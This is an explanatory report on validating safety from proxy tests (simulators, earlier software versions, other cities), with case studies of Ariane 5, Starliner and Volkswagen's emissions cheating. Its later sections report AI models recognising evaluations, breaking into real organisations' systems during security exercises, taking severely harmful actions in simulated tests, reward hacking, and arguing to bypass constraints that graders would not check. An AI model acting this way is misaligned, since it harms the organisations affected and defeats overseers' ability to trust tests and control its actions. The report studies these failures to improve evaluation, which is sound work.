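Developers can also prepare a set of hard scenarios before testing the vehicle. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes how to build a library of critical scenarios and use importance sampling to choose among them. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines importance sampling with control variates to estimate accident rates in overtaking.

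Developers often use a model of some other vehicle or driver to predict which scenarios will be critical. The tested vehicle may struggle with different scenarios. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch the surrogate-to-real gap in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*. They start with a neural network trained to predict a stand-in system's failures. For most tests they choose a scenario that the network rates as risky, but for a fixed share, such as 20%, they choose at random. They regularly retrain the network on the tested vehicle's results, so its predictions gradually become specific to that vehicle.

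Because some tests are chosen at random, they will eventually reach every kind of failure, but this could take very long. If the network wrongly rates a one-in-a-million scenario as safe, and a fifth of the tests are random, engineers would need about five million tests, on average, to encounter it.

Yang and colleagues tried their method on three simple simulated worlds, including one in which a two-legged figure walks over pits and stumps. After 150,000 tests, the network was much better at distinguishing failures from passes, and in one world its average precision (a score from 0 to 1) rose from 0.12 to 0.59. They also built a version for developers who can run few tests, which combines several ready-made predictors and adjusts only the weight given to each. But they evaluated this version after 10,000 tests, far more than most teams could run on a real vehicle. One of its three predictors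 had also been trained on the system under test, so the method mostly had to find the most reliable one.

### Searching for failures on the target

Engineers who only want to find and fix failures don't need an unbiased estimate, so they are free to test wherever they expect trouble. In their 2026 study, Parashar and colleagues use a proxy to search for failures in repeated rounds:

1. Train a surrogate model on the target tests run so far, starting with a few random ones.
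2. Pick out candidate scenarios that differ from those already tested.
3. Predict the target's risk in each candidate, and correct the prediction using proxy results from similar scenarios.
4. Group the candidates that look dangerous, and run one from each group on the target.
5. Add the results and start again.

The correction in step 3 uses the same formula as *Sim2Val*, but applies it to a small neighbourhood of similar scenarios instead of all scenarios. It also uses the surrogate model's predictions in place of real results, so it can't remove the model's own errors. These errors do little harm because the target test in step 4 shows whether the scenario really causes a failure.

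Parashar and colleagues tried the method on four tasks:

| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's path | Replay of recorded drives | Simulation in which the car's actions affect what happens next |
| Picking up a drinks can | Simulated robot arm | The same arm in a simulation with more visual noise |
| Detecting vehicles | Computer-generated street images | The real images they imitate |
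| Following speed commands | Simulated four-legged robot | Real four-legged robot |

The walking robot was the only physical target. The researchers report finding up to twice as many failures as random choice and other search methods, but most of the differences in their tables are smaller. In path planning, 32% of the scenarios they tested were failures, compared with 21–23% for random choice and about 27% for BAMS, another method that combines low- and high-fidelity tests. On the real robot, their method scored 0.6 for failures found and BAMS scored 0.5, with a spread of about 0.1 between repeated searches. Their method also found severe failures that BAMS missed.

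Many of the robot's failures came from its surroundings. The researchers tested it inside a square of cardboard boxes, and when a fast command took it close to the edge, its obstacle avoidance stopped it. This counted as a failure to follow the command, although stopping was probably the safest thing the robot could do. The proxy and the real robot also ran different control software, so the differences between their results don't come only from errors in the simulated physics.

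The proxy helped more where its correlation with the real system was higher. In vehicle detection, where the correlation was about 0.5, 24% of the chosen images were failures with the proxy. Without it, 14% were failures, even after the researchers gave the surrogate model extra samples to make up for the missing proxy results. In path planning, where the correlation was only about 0.15 in the dangerous regions, removing the proxy raised the share of failures from 32% to 35%, though the failures were a little less varied.

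The number of failures found also trades off against their variety. In vehicle detection, when Parashar and colleagues removed the preference for unexplored scenarios, failures rose from 24% to at least 30% of the chosen images. But these failures were more alike, and five different defects are usually more useful to an engineer than ten versions of the same one.

### From fast simulators to slow ones

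A search can also move between several proxies. *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (2018) proposes ranking test methods by fidelity, from records of similar vehicles at the bottom through simulation and augmented reality to road tests at the top. Testers then combine all the results in a statistical model and use it to help choose where to test next. The model still works if the ranking is wrong, but less accurately.

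*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes a method that finds a failure in a fast, simple simulator, then uses it to guide a search in a slow, detailed one. The second search starts just before the end of the sequence of events that led to the failure and works backwards, adjusting the events as it goes, so it can often recover a failure that happens slightly differently in the detailed simulator. It can also reject failures that occur only in the simple one. In a range of case studies, this was faster than using the detailed simulator from the start.

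In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) choose a simulator for each scenario. They ran 592 scenarios in both a fast and a slow simulator and trained a model to predict when the two would agree. During the search, a scenario goes to the fast simulator if the model predicts agreement with high confidence, and otherwise to the slow one. The table shows the average number of failures per search, counting only those that also occurred in the slow simulator. Every method had the same amount of time for a given scenario.

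| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Slow simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone, with 31% fewer slow runs. The fast simulator was nearly useless by itself. In the cutting-in scenario, it completed about 600 tests per search without finding any failure that the slow simulator confirmed.

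In the motorway scenario, most of SimFusion's improvement over the slow simulator alone seems to have come from mixing the two simulators, which any team that has both could do without training a model. SimFusion found only 17–22% more failures than choosing between the simulators at random, so random choice must have found about 36 failures per search in that scenario, more than twice as many as the slow simulator alone. Sorokin and colleagues, however, attribute the gains to their model, not to having two simulators.

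The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but almost always because the system passed in both. The researchers also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one, where 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the motorway scenarios failed. A team using SimFusion would find many more failures in the same time, but couldn't assume the remaining scenarios were safe. The slow simulators were also proxies, and the study didn't check any of the failures on a real car.

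### When the target cannot be tested

None of these methods can give reliable results for a target that nobody has tested. Without target tests, engineers have no average to correct, and they cannot calculate β or confirm that a failure on the proxy also happens on the target.

A similar problem arises when engineers can test most scenarios but not the most dangerous ones. Suppose 1% of a car's encounters are too dangerous to stage. Paired tests might measure the car's performance very precisely in the other 99%, but even if it never failed there, its overall failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 in a million encounters.

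## Can a safety record carry over from an earlier version or another place?

A new software version has no safety record when it is released, though the previous version may have driven tens of millions of miles. The same problem arises when a car moves to another city or a manufacturer builds a component into a different product. In each case, engineers have a proxy with a long record and must decide how much of that record to count.

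Counting all of the earlier record assumes that the change made no difference. If an update makes a car misread flashing lights, the miles driven before the update are no evidence against that fault. But counting none of the record is also hard to defend, because a developer who corrected one line of the parking software would have to treat the car as if it had never been driven. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, point out that small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do. The old record is therefore still relevant, but less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

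### Proven in use

Engineers call an argument from past service a proven-in-use argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) works out when such an argument is sound. Software doesn't wear out, and it normally produces the same error whenever it gets the same inputs. Its failures look random because the inputs that trigger them occur at random. If a program has many independent faults and each is rarely triggered, its failures occur at a roughly constant average rate, which engineers can estimate from hours of use.

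A safety record carries over only if the environment triggers faults about as often in the new use as in the old. A unit that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket failed on Ariane 5, where the flight conditions were different. The item must also stay the same, and Schäbe and Braband say that fixing a bug usually makes it a different component. Someone must also record every failure, how long each unit was in use, and when it was out of service. If customers report only one failure in five, a million hours with no reported failures would limit the true rate to about 15 per million hours, not the 3 that the rule of three gives.

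According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past service as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. The standard grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. Schäbe and Braband cite a minimum of 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for level 1, which is the rule of three applied to a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. They estimate that the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, had run for only about 50,000 hours before the first accident. Its faults had been there from the start, but one appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds.

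The European railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours and at least two years of experience for levels 3 and 4. A million hours without a failure puts an upper bound of about 3 per million hours on the failure rate. That is still 30 times the maximum rate level 3 allows, so such a record can support other evidence but can't replace it.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force, but a new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on the part that covers proven-in-use statistics closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, and the draft has new wording, explanations and examples on the subject. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also allows proven-in-use arguments. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises both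 standards for not specifying how much weight to give a belief that the new case is no worse than the old one. It says assessors therefore tend to accept the whole record or none of it.

### Stating only what one can defend

Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to count part of a record. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it as results arrive. Someone may have good grounds for being 90% sure that a car meets its design goal, but hardly anyone has grounds for assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors often choose a prior that makes the mathematics easy, and when there are few or no failures, that choice can determine the result.

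In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system's safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. In its example, the developers aim for a hundredth of the human fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before any road tests, the assessor is 90% sure that the developers have succeeded, and wants to become 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

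The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car there is unacceptable, but it is harder to tell from a good car than a worse one would be. The odds that the car is acceptable start at 9 to 1, and after n miles without a death they are

9 · ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n ≈ 9 · e^(n(p − ε)).

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

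The rule of three would require 275 million miles. The whole reduction in miles comes from the assessor's initial belief that the car meets the goal, and an assessor who was only 10% sure of that would need 476 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a safety subsystem simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means, and on how often similar verified systems have turned out to be sound. Even so, 90% is high confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers when it has not yet driven on a road.

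*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that the method is conservative only relative to the stated beliefs, the question and the statistical model. For instance, the calculation above assumes that each mile is independent of the others. If failures come in clusters, the result may be too optimistic.

### Two cities, two versions

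Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that has driven without a death in City A and is about to move to City B. The same mathematics applies when Version B of the software replaces Version A. The assessor is again 90% sure that the old case met the goal, and also assigns a probability, φ, that the new case is no worse than the old. The assessor assumes nothing directly about whether the new case meets the goal.

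With φ = 0.8, the most pessimistic prior contains three possibilities. The table's last column, calculated from the paper's formula, shows how their probabilities change after 69 million old miles without a death.

| Possibility | Before any driving | After 69 million old miles |
|---|---|---|
| Both cases meet the goal | 70% | 74% |
| Both are slightly worse than human drivers | 10% | 5% |
| The old case is almost perfect, but the new one is slightly worse than human drivers | 20% | 21% |

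The old version's miles without a death halve the probability of the second possibility, because a car that bad would have had about an even chance of killing someone over that distance. They don't reduce the probability of the third. An almost perfect old version would have driven those miles without a death however bad its replacement was, so the old record can't show whether the change made the car less safe.

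The formula also gives the number of new fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the new case:

| φ | With no old record | With 69 million old miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million | 0 |
| 0.99 | 79 million | 19 million |
| 0.95 | 112 million | 72 million |
| 0.9 | 144 million | 117 million |
| 0.8 | 194 million | 177 million |

(Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as about 170 million.) When φ is 1, an old mile counts as much as a new one. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the new driving required, and at φ = 0.8 the 69 million old miles reduce that requirement by only 17 million.

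The new version needs 177 million miles, whereas the old one needed only 69 million. Discarding the old record and starting again would not lower the requirement to 69 million, because that figure depends on being 90% sure that the car meets its goal, and in this model the assessor has that belief only about the old version. An assessor who can defend the same belief about the new version should state it as well. Salako and colleagues worked out that case in their 2021 paper.

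A longer record doesn't solve the problem either. At φ = 0.8, the number of new miles required falls to a minimum of about 161 million when the old record reaches roughly 360 million miles, then rises. After ten billion clean old miles, it would be 258 million, more than with no old record. A longer clean record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and the assessor has not ruled out that the new version is worse in that case.

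Whether evidence that the old version was safe should lower confidence in the new one depends on what φ means. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) distinguishes two situations. In the first, a team builds the replacement from scratch with better methods, and φ is how often such methods produce a system at least as safe as the older methods do. If the old system was exceptionally safe, its replacement may well be less safe. In the second, engineers add something that should help however safe the old system was, such as an independent monitor that can stop the car. The paper calls this unconditional improvement. Confidence in the new version keeps rising as the old version's record of safe operation grows, but that record alone can never raise it above φ.

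### Replacing a system with a better one

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they replace a reactor's old shutdown system. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for systems that act only on demand, and calculates the new system's average probability of failing on a demand in the worst case.

Suppose the old system is known to fail on one demand in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The new system's worst-case average failure rate is then about one in ten, because the assessor's beliefs allow a 10% chance that it always fails. A few passed tests rule out anything so extreme. In another example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's rate is at most one in 1,000. Ten passed tests then reduce the worst-case average to about one in 200, and 1,000 bring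 it close to one in 1,000.

The worst-case average stays at that level however many more tests the new system passes. The assessor has said only that the old system is probably no worse than one in 1,000 and that the new one is probably no worse than the old, so both could be exactly that bad. To lower the average, the assessor needs grounds for believing that the old system was much better than the limit. If the assessor has a 50% belief that the old system has no faults, 10,000 passes bring the worst-case average down to about one in 27,000.

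Littlewood and colleagues also show that someone who is certain the new system is better will be too optimistic if they use the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one and then update them with the new system's tests, even though this seems cautious. In one of their examples, the old system's average probability of failure is about one in 1,000. After the new system passes 100,000 tests, this shortcut gives an average of about one in 112,000, while the conservative answer is about one in 38,000, three times as high. The shortcut practically rules out bad old systems, because they would almost never pass so many tests. But a replacement for a bad system might have improved just enough to pass the tests without becoming really good.

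### From winter to summer

In their 2026 framework, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply these ideas to a car that drives in the same city with the same software, first in autumn and winter, then in spring and summer. They want confidence that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. The assessor is 80% sure that the car meets a stricter goal of no more than one failure in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% sure that it fails no more often in summer than in winter.

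They find that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. This weight follows from the assessor's stated beliefs rather than a direct choice, and it shrinks as the winter record grows. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they put the confidence at 84%, and adding the 1,000 winter scenarios raises it to 90%.

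Those two percentages look too high for a worst case. Consider someone who gives these probabilities to four possibilities:

- 70% that the car exactly meets its goal in both seasons
- 10% that it narrowly misses the one-in-1,000 limit in both
- 10% that it is perfect in winter but narrowly misses the limit in summer
- 10% that it always fails in winter but meets its goal in summer

The last possibility is silly, but the four together satisfy every constraint in the paper and lead to 83% and 85%. By this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, so the case for a partial weight still holds.

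The 90% confidence that summer is no worse rests on the share of adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. The lower share implies a lower failure rate in summer if the car fails more often in adverse scenarios than in ordinary ones, and if neither rate changes with the season. The second condition could easily be false. If the car fails in one adverse scenario in 1,000 and one ordinary scenario in 10,000, its overall failure rate is about 2.3 per 10,000 in winter and 1.8 in summer. But if summer cyclists doubled the failure rate in ordinary scenarios, the summer figure would be 2.7. The paper also gives no formula for deriving a φ of 0.9 from the two shares, so that number is a judgement.

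In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects to using a single failure rate for all miles and shows that doing so can make even conservative Bayesian results optimistic. Suppose only 5% of a car's 69 million fatality-free miles were in rain. By the rule of three, its fatality rate in rain could still be nearly one per million miles. In a city where half the miles were driven in rain, fatalities in rain alone could then bring the car's overall rate to about 40 times the human rate. Popov proposes estimating a separate rate for each condition and weighting the rates by how often each condition occurs. Assessors could then reuse the dry miles for dry roads and see how little they know about wet ones.

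### Is a retrained network no worse?

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes, the harder case, to future work. When a programmer fixes a bug in hand-written code, engineers can often trace which situations the fix affects. Training a neural network changes numbers that affect its response to almost everything. A network retrained to recognise electric scooters might get worse at recognising prams, and nobody can identify the affected cases by examining the changed numbers.

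One way to set φ is to look at how often similar changes have made a system less reliable, as Salako and colleagues suggest. If a company had retrained its network 20 times and never made it worse, the same arithmetic as the rule of three would support a φ of only about 0.86, at 95% confidence. Supporting 0.99 would take 299 such updates. The company would also have to know that each update had made the car no worse. Checking this for fatal crashes would require the miles of driving it hoped to avoid, so in practice it would have to rely on more frequent events such as minor collisions.

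Engineers can also replay recorded scenarios through both versions. This is a good way to find new mistakes, but finding none proves little about very rare ones. If 100,000 replays produced no new failure, the new version could still fail in 3 scenarios per 100,000 that the old one would have passed. If each scenario covered a mile and those failures were fatal, that would be roughly 3,000 times the human fatality rate.

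A separate safety monitor gives a better reason for confidence, because engineers can leave it unchanged when they retrain the network. But the monitor's value depends on which mistakes the network makes. Suppose the old network made 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and the monitor caught 99 of them. If a retrained network made only 20 and the monitor caught 15, five mistakes would go uncaught instead of one, even though the network had improved. Engineers therefore have to test the network and the monitor together after each update.

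For a retrained network, a φ of 0.8 or 0.9 seems much easier to defend than 0.99, but at those values the old miles only slightly reduce the new driving needed. The developer then has to collect evidence without exposing too many people to an unproven version. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose starting with a small number of vehicles and using their safe operation to justify each increase in fleet size. A serious fault would then be more likely to show up while only a few cars were running the new version.

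## How have proxies misled engineers?

The best records of misleading proxies come from accident inquiries and prosecutions. Simulations that give the right answer don't lead to such investigations, so people report failures more often than successes. The cases below therefore show how proxies mislead engineers, but experiments with paired tests, like those on the small cars, are a better guide to how often this happens.

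### A guidance unit missing from the simulation

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its ignition sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the official inquiry report (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traced the loss to the two guidance units that measured the rocket's motion and orientation. Their design, especially their software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

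The fault was in a routine that aligns the sensors before launch. The routine has no use in flight, but on earlier Ariane rockets the engineers kept it running for a while after lift-off so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but its engineers apparently kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

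The alignment routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large ten seconds before the routine would have switched itself off. The designers had specified that a unit should shut down after any error of this kind, because they expected errors to come from broken hardware, which the backup unit could cover. But the backup ran the same software and shut down first, and the active unit followed about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

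Engineers had simulated Ariane 5's complete flight many times, with much of the real equipment connected. But they had replaced both guidance units with software modules that reproduced only the units' output, not their internal workings, so nothing in the modules could overflow. Engineers had also tested the real unit rigorously by itself, but never on Ariane 5's trajectory.

| | Real guidance unit | Ariane 5 trajectory |
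|---|---|---|
| Tests of the unit alone | Yes | No |
| Simulations of the complete flight | No | Yes |
| First flight | Yes | Yes |

The same kind of gap exists when a proxy has been tested at night and on wet roads but never on a wet road at night. Each team could reasonably think that the other tests covered what its own left out.

The project originally planned to include the real units in the test and feed them artificial sensor signals, but dropped this plan in 1992 for four reasons. The units would already have passed their own tests, and engineers could simulate a unit's failures only with a model. The test electronics couldn't produce signals precise enough to check the navigation, and the simulation updated every 6 milliseconds while the units worked in steps of 1 millisecond. Lions and colleagues accepted all four arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision, because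 a system test also has to show that the parts work together. They would have put up with less precise signals to have the real units in the test.

The engineers had chosen the proxy with higher fidelity in one sense, because the software modules tested the navigation more accurately, but the modules did not test the program that failed. Comparing them with the real units on Ariane 4's trajectory would not have exposed the problem either, since the number stayed within its limit on that trajectory and the outputs would have agreed.

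Lions and colleagues describe a ground test that could have caught the fault. Engineers would feed the unit the accelerations of an Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rotations. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the trajectory of the actual flight, and it failed as it had in flight.

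A calculation might have been enough to reveal the problem. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, reasoning that each was physically limited or had a large margin. Lions and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

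### A test that stopped too early, and an out-of-date map

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the International Space Station, first flew in December 2019, without a crew. It was supposed to set its clock from its Atlas V rocket during the final countdown, but a coding error made it do so nearly 11 hours before launch, according to NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), which also includes the first findings on Starliner. After separation, the capsule's software therefore skipped the engine burn that should have put it into a stable orbit. Controllers commanded the burn from the ground, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station.

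While the capsule was still in orbit, engineers searched the rest of its software and found a second error. Before re-entry, Starliner jettisons its service module, which carries most of its thrusters. The module's controller had the wrong thruster map, a file describing the module's thrusters and valves, so the module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

NASA concluded that both errors arose in design and coding, and that the tests missed them although they were detectable. It found no simple cause, but described numerous points at which Boeing's processes should or could have caught them. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, gave a more specific account of how the tests missed them, which Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* quotes at length.

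Boeing and the rocket's operator had simulated the launch together, but they stopped the simulation when the capsule separated. The missed burn was due about half an hour after lift-off, and Mulholland said that running the simulation for some minutes longer would have revealed the error. Boeing tested the rest of the mission in separate pieces, partly because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Splitting a test this way can hide errors that carry over from one piece to the next, because someone has to supply the starting conditions for each piece and will naturally supply the ones the previous piece should have produced, such as a correct clock.

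Testing missed the thruster error because Boeing used an emulator, a program that imitates a piece of hardware, while the real controller was in New Mexico for engine firings. The controller needed one map for the complete spacecraft and another for the service module after separation, but Boeing had loaded only the first. The emulator also lacked the second map, so the test could not reveal the error. By the time of the flight, the real controller was back in the laboratory. While the spacecraft was in orbit, engineers ran the separation sequence on the controller, in effect completing a paired test. They found the error and sent a correction to the capsule before re-entry.

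Mulholland worked for the company at fault, but NASA's recommendations fit his account. In March 2020 NASA called for better end-to-end tests and for emulators similar enough to the flight system to uncover problems. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) lists 80 final recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. They included an end-to-end test before every flight, which Boeing had not done before the first flight. According to BGR, this test should use as much flight hardware as available.

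Longer software tests could not have fixed all of Starliner's problems. When it first carried astronauts, in 2024, five thrusters failed as it approached the station. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk despite this warning. NASA's inspector general also found that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing, partly because the company was using components that had flown before (NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* does not expect Starliner to be certified before 2027). Ariane's engineers had also trusted a flight record, and the proven-in-use rules are meant to limit such trust.

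### A test that the car could recognise

American regulators tested a diesel car's emissions by driving it through a fixed schedule of speeds on laboratory rollers that stood in for the road. In 2014 Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues at West Virginia University published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, for which they used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on the rollers.

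Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems, then admitted in September 2015 that its software recognised when a car was being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation that month listed the clues the software used, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

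Unlike the engineers behind Ariane and Starliner, who made mistakes, those at Volkswagen set out to deceive. Their case also shows why repeating a test can't help once the system recognises it. Suppose an inspector thinks a car is equally likely to have or not have software that cheats when it detects a test. Either car would pass in the laboratory every time, so after a hundred passes the odds are still even. More accurate rollers would not have changed this unless they also removed the clues that the software used to detect the test. Driving the car on an ordinary road did remove them. A week after the notice, the agency told manufacturers that it would also test cars in other conditions found in normal driving, which makes a test harder to recognise.

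An AI model can come to suspect that it is being tested without anyone programming it to. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation because many of their training tasks are simulations. It also expects testing to get harder as models become more capable, partly because they may recognise when they are being evaluated and behave better.

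### A simulation connected to the internet

Models can also mistake the real world for a test, as some of Anthropic's did in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a made-up company's computers, a proxy for a real company's. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

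The testing error was a misunderstanding about internet access between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the exercises. Neither knew that the connection was open. Anthropic was running the models without the safeguards of its released products so that it could measure what they could do, which was safe only if the exercise was sealed off. Anthropic wrote in its report that it would have helped to test every possible route to the internet beforehand and to watch the logs during the exercise. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so there was plenty of time for monitoring to work. Anthropic also thought that a prompt stating which systems were part of the exercise would probably have kept the models away from the others.

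Anthropic found the three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. That search missed a set of runs, in which the company found a fourth incident in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. (A further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported, had a different cause. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.)

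In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as part of the exercise. It revised this view in its September assessment, after restarting one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its run and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task, and that the company had relied too much on what its models wrote about their own beliefs.

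The July report had also described the behaviour of the newest of the three models, an unreleased one, as somewhat reassuring, because it stopped by itself after realising that its target was real. When Anthropic later restarted that model from the same point, it backed off in only about 5.5% of runs. The original run had been lucky, so even though it took place on the real internet, it was a poor guide to how the model usually behaved in that situation.

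Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown how badly the models could behave. None of the tests had combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that could not be solved within its permitted scope. The company has since built simulated exercises that do. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

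These percentages don't show how often any of the models would do harm outside a test. In every run with a harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. A model that behaves worse when it detects a test could produce false alarms, whereas Volkswagen's cars gave false confidence because they behaved better when they detected one. But the original incidents show that a model can wrongly decide that it is in a test, so Anthropic can't dismiss the harmful runs as products of the simulation. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The results are still decent evidence that Mythos 5 was more dangerous than the two newer models.

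### Tuning a system until it passes

Engineers normally use a proxy's failures to improve the target, which makes the proxy's later passes less informative. The proxy described earlier caught 7 of a target's 10 failures in 1,000 scenarios. If engineers fix those 7 and nothing else changes, the target is much safer, but the proxy can't detect the 3 failures that remain. The unchanged proxy used to catch 70% of the failures and now catches none. New scenarios of the same kinds in the same simulator wouldn't help, because they would miss the same failures. To find the remaining failures, the engineers would need to test a different proxy or the target itself.

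Machine learning makes this problem worse because training automatically strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that exploits a flaw in the test. AI researchers call such exploitation reward hacking. The navigation controllers that learned to slide along simulated walls are an example.

To test how training that encourages reward hacking affects a model outside its training tasks, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 this way. It then gave the variant and eight ordinary Claude models a security exercise that they couldn't complete honestly. The exercise was a simplified imitation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The variant attacked the simulated platform in 38% of runs, though its true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. None of the ordinary models did, including the ordinary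 version of Opus 4.8, so the special training seems to have caused the attacks, though the comparison took place entirely in simulation.

Milder examples appeared in ordinary training. In about 2% of Mythos 5's late training runs, Anthropic's automatic classifier found that the model recognised a constraint and then argued for bypassing it. The most common argument, made in 42% of flagged runs, was that the tests would not check whether it had complied. In one case the model noted that force-closing a program broke its instructions, but did it anyway because its grade depended only on a file's final state. The share of such runs did not rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that training directly rewarded this behaviour.

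Anthropic had also made two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on a few tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, on which it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second, trained without them, did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, which check for harmful or dishonest behaviour. Anthropic released the second version because the difference was within the usual variation between training runs and employees found that version much more usable. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model. The alignment tests had correctly favoured the first version, but they were too noisy to outweigh the employees' clear preference.

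Developers can guard against tuning by judging a system with a test that nobody used while developing it. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both averaged below 2 on the same measure of biased reasoning, a behaviour Anthropic had not been tracking closely when it trained them. Their scores are therefore better evidence than a good result on a test the developers had been trying to pass. But Anthropic has now made the simulated security exercises a standard part of its pre-release testing. If developers adjust future models until they do well in those exercises, a good result will be weaker evidence than it is now.

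## When do regulators accept evidence from a proxy?

Regulators sometimes accept tests on a proxy in place of an earlier stage of testing, but rarely as the final evidence of safety. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulation of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery. Three months later, it allowed a human trial based only on simulated tests.

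### Three hundred virtual patients

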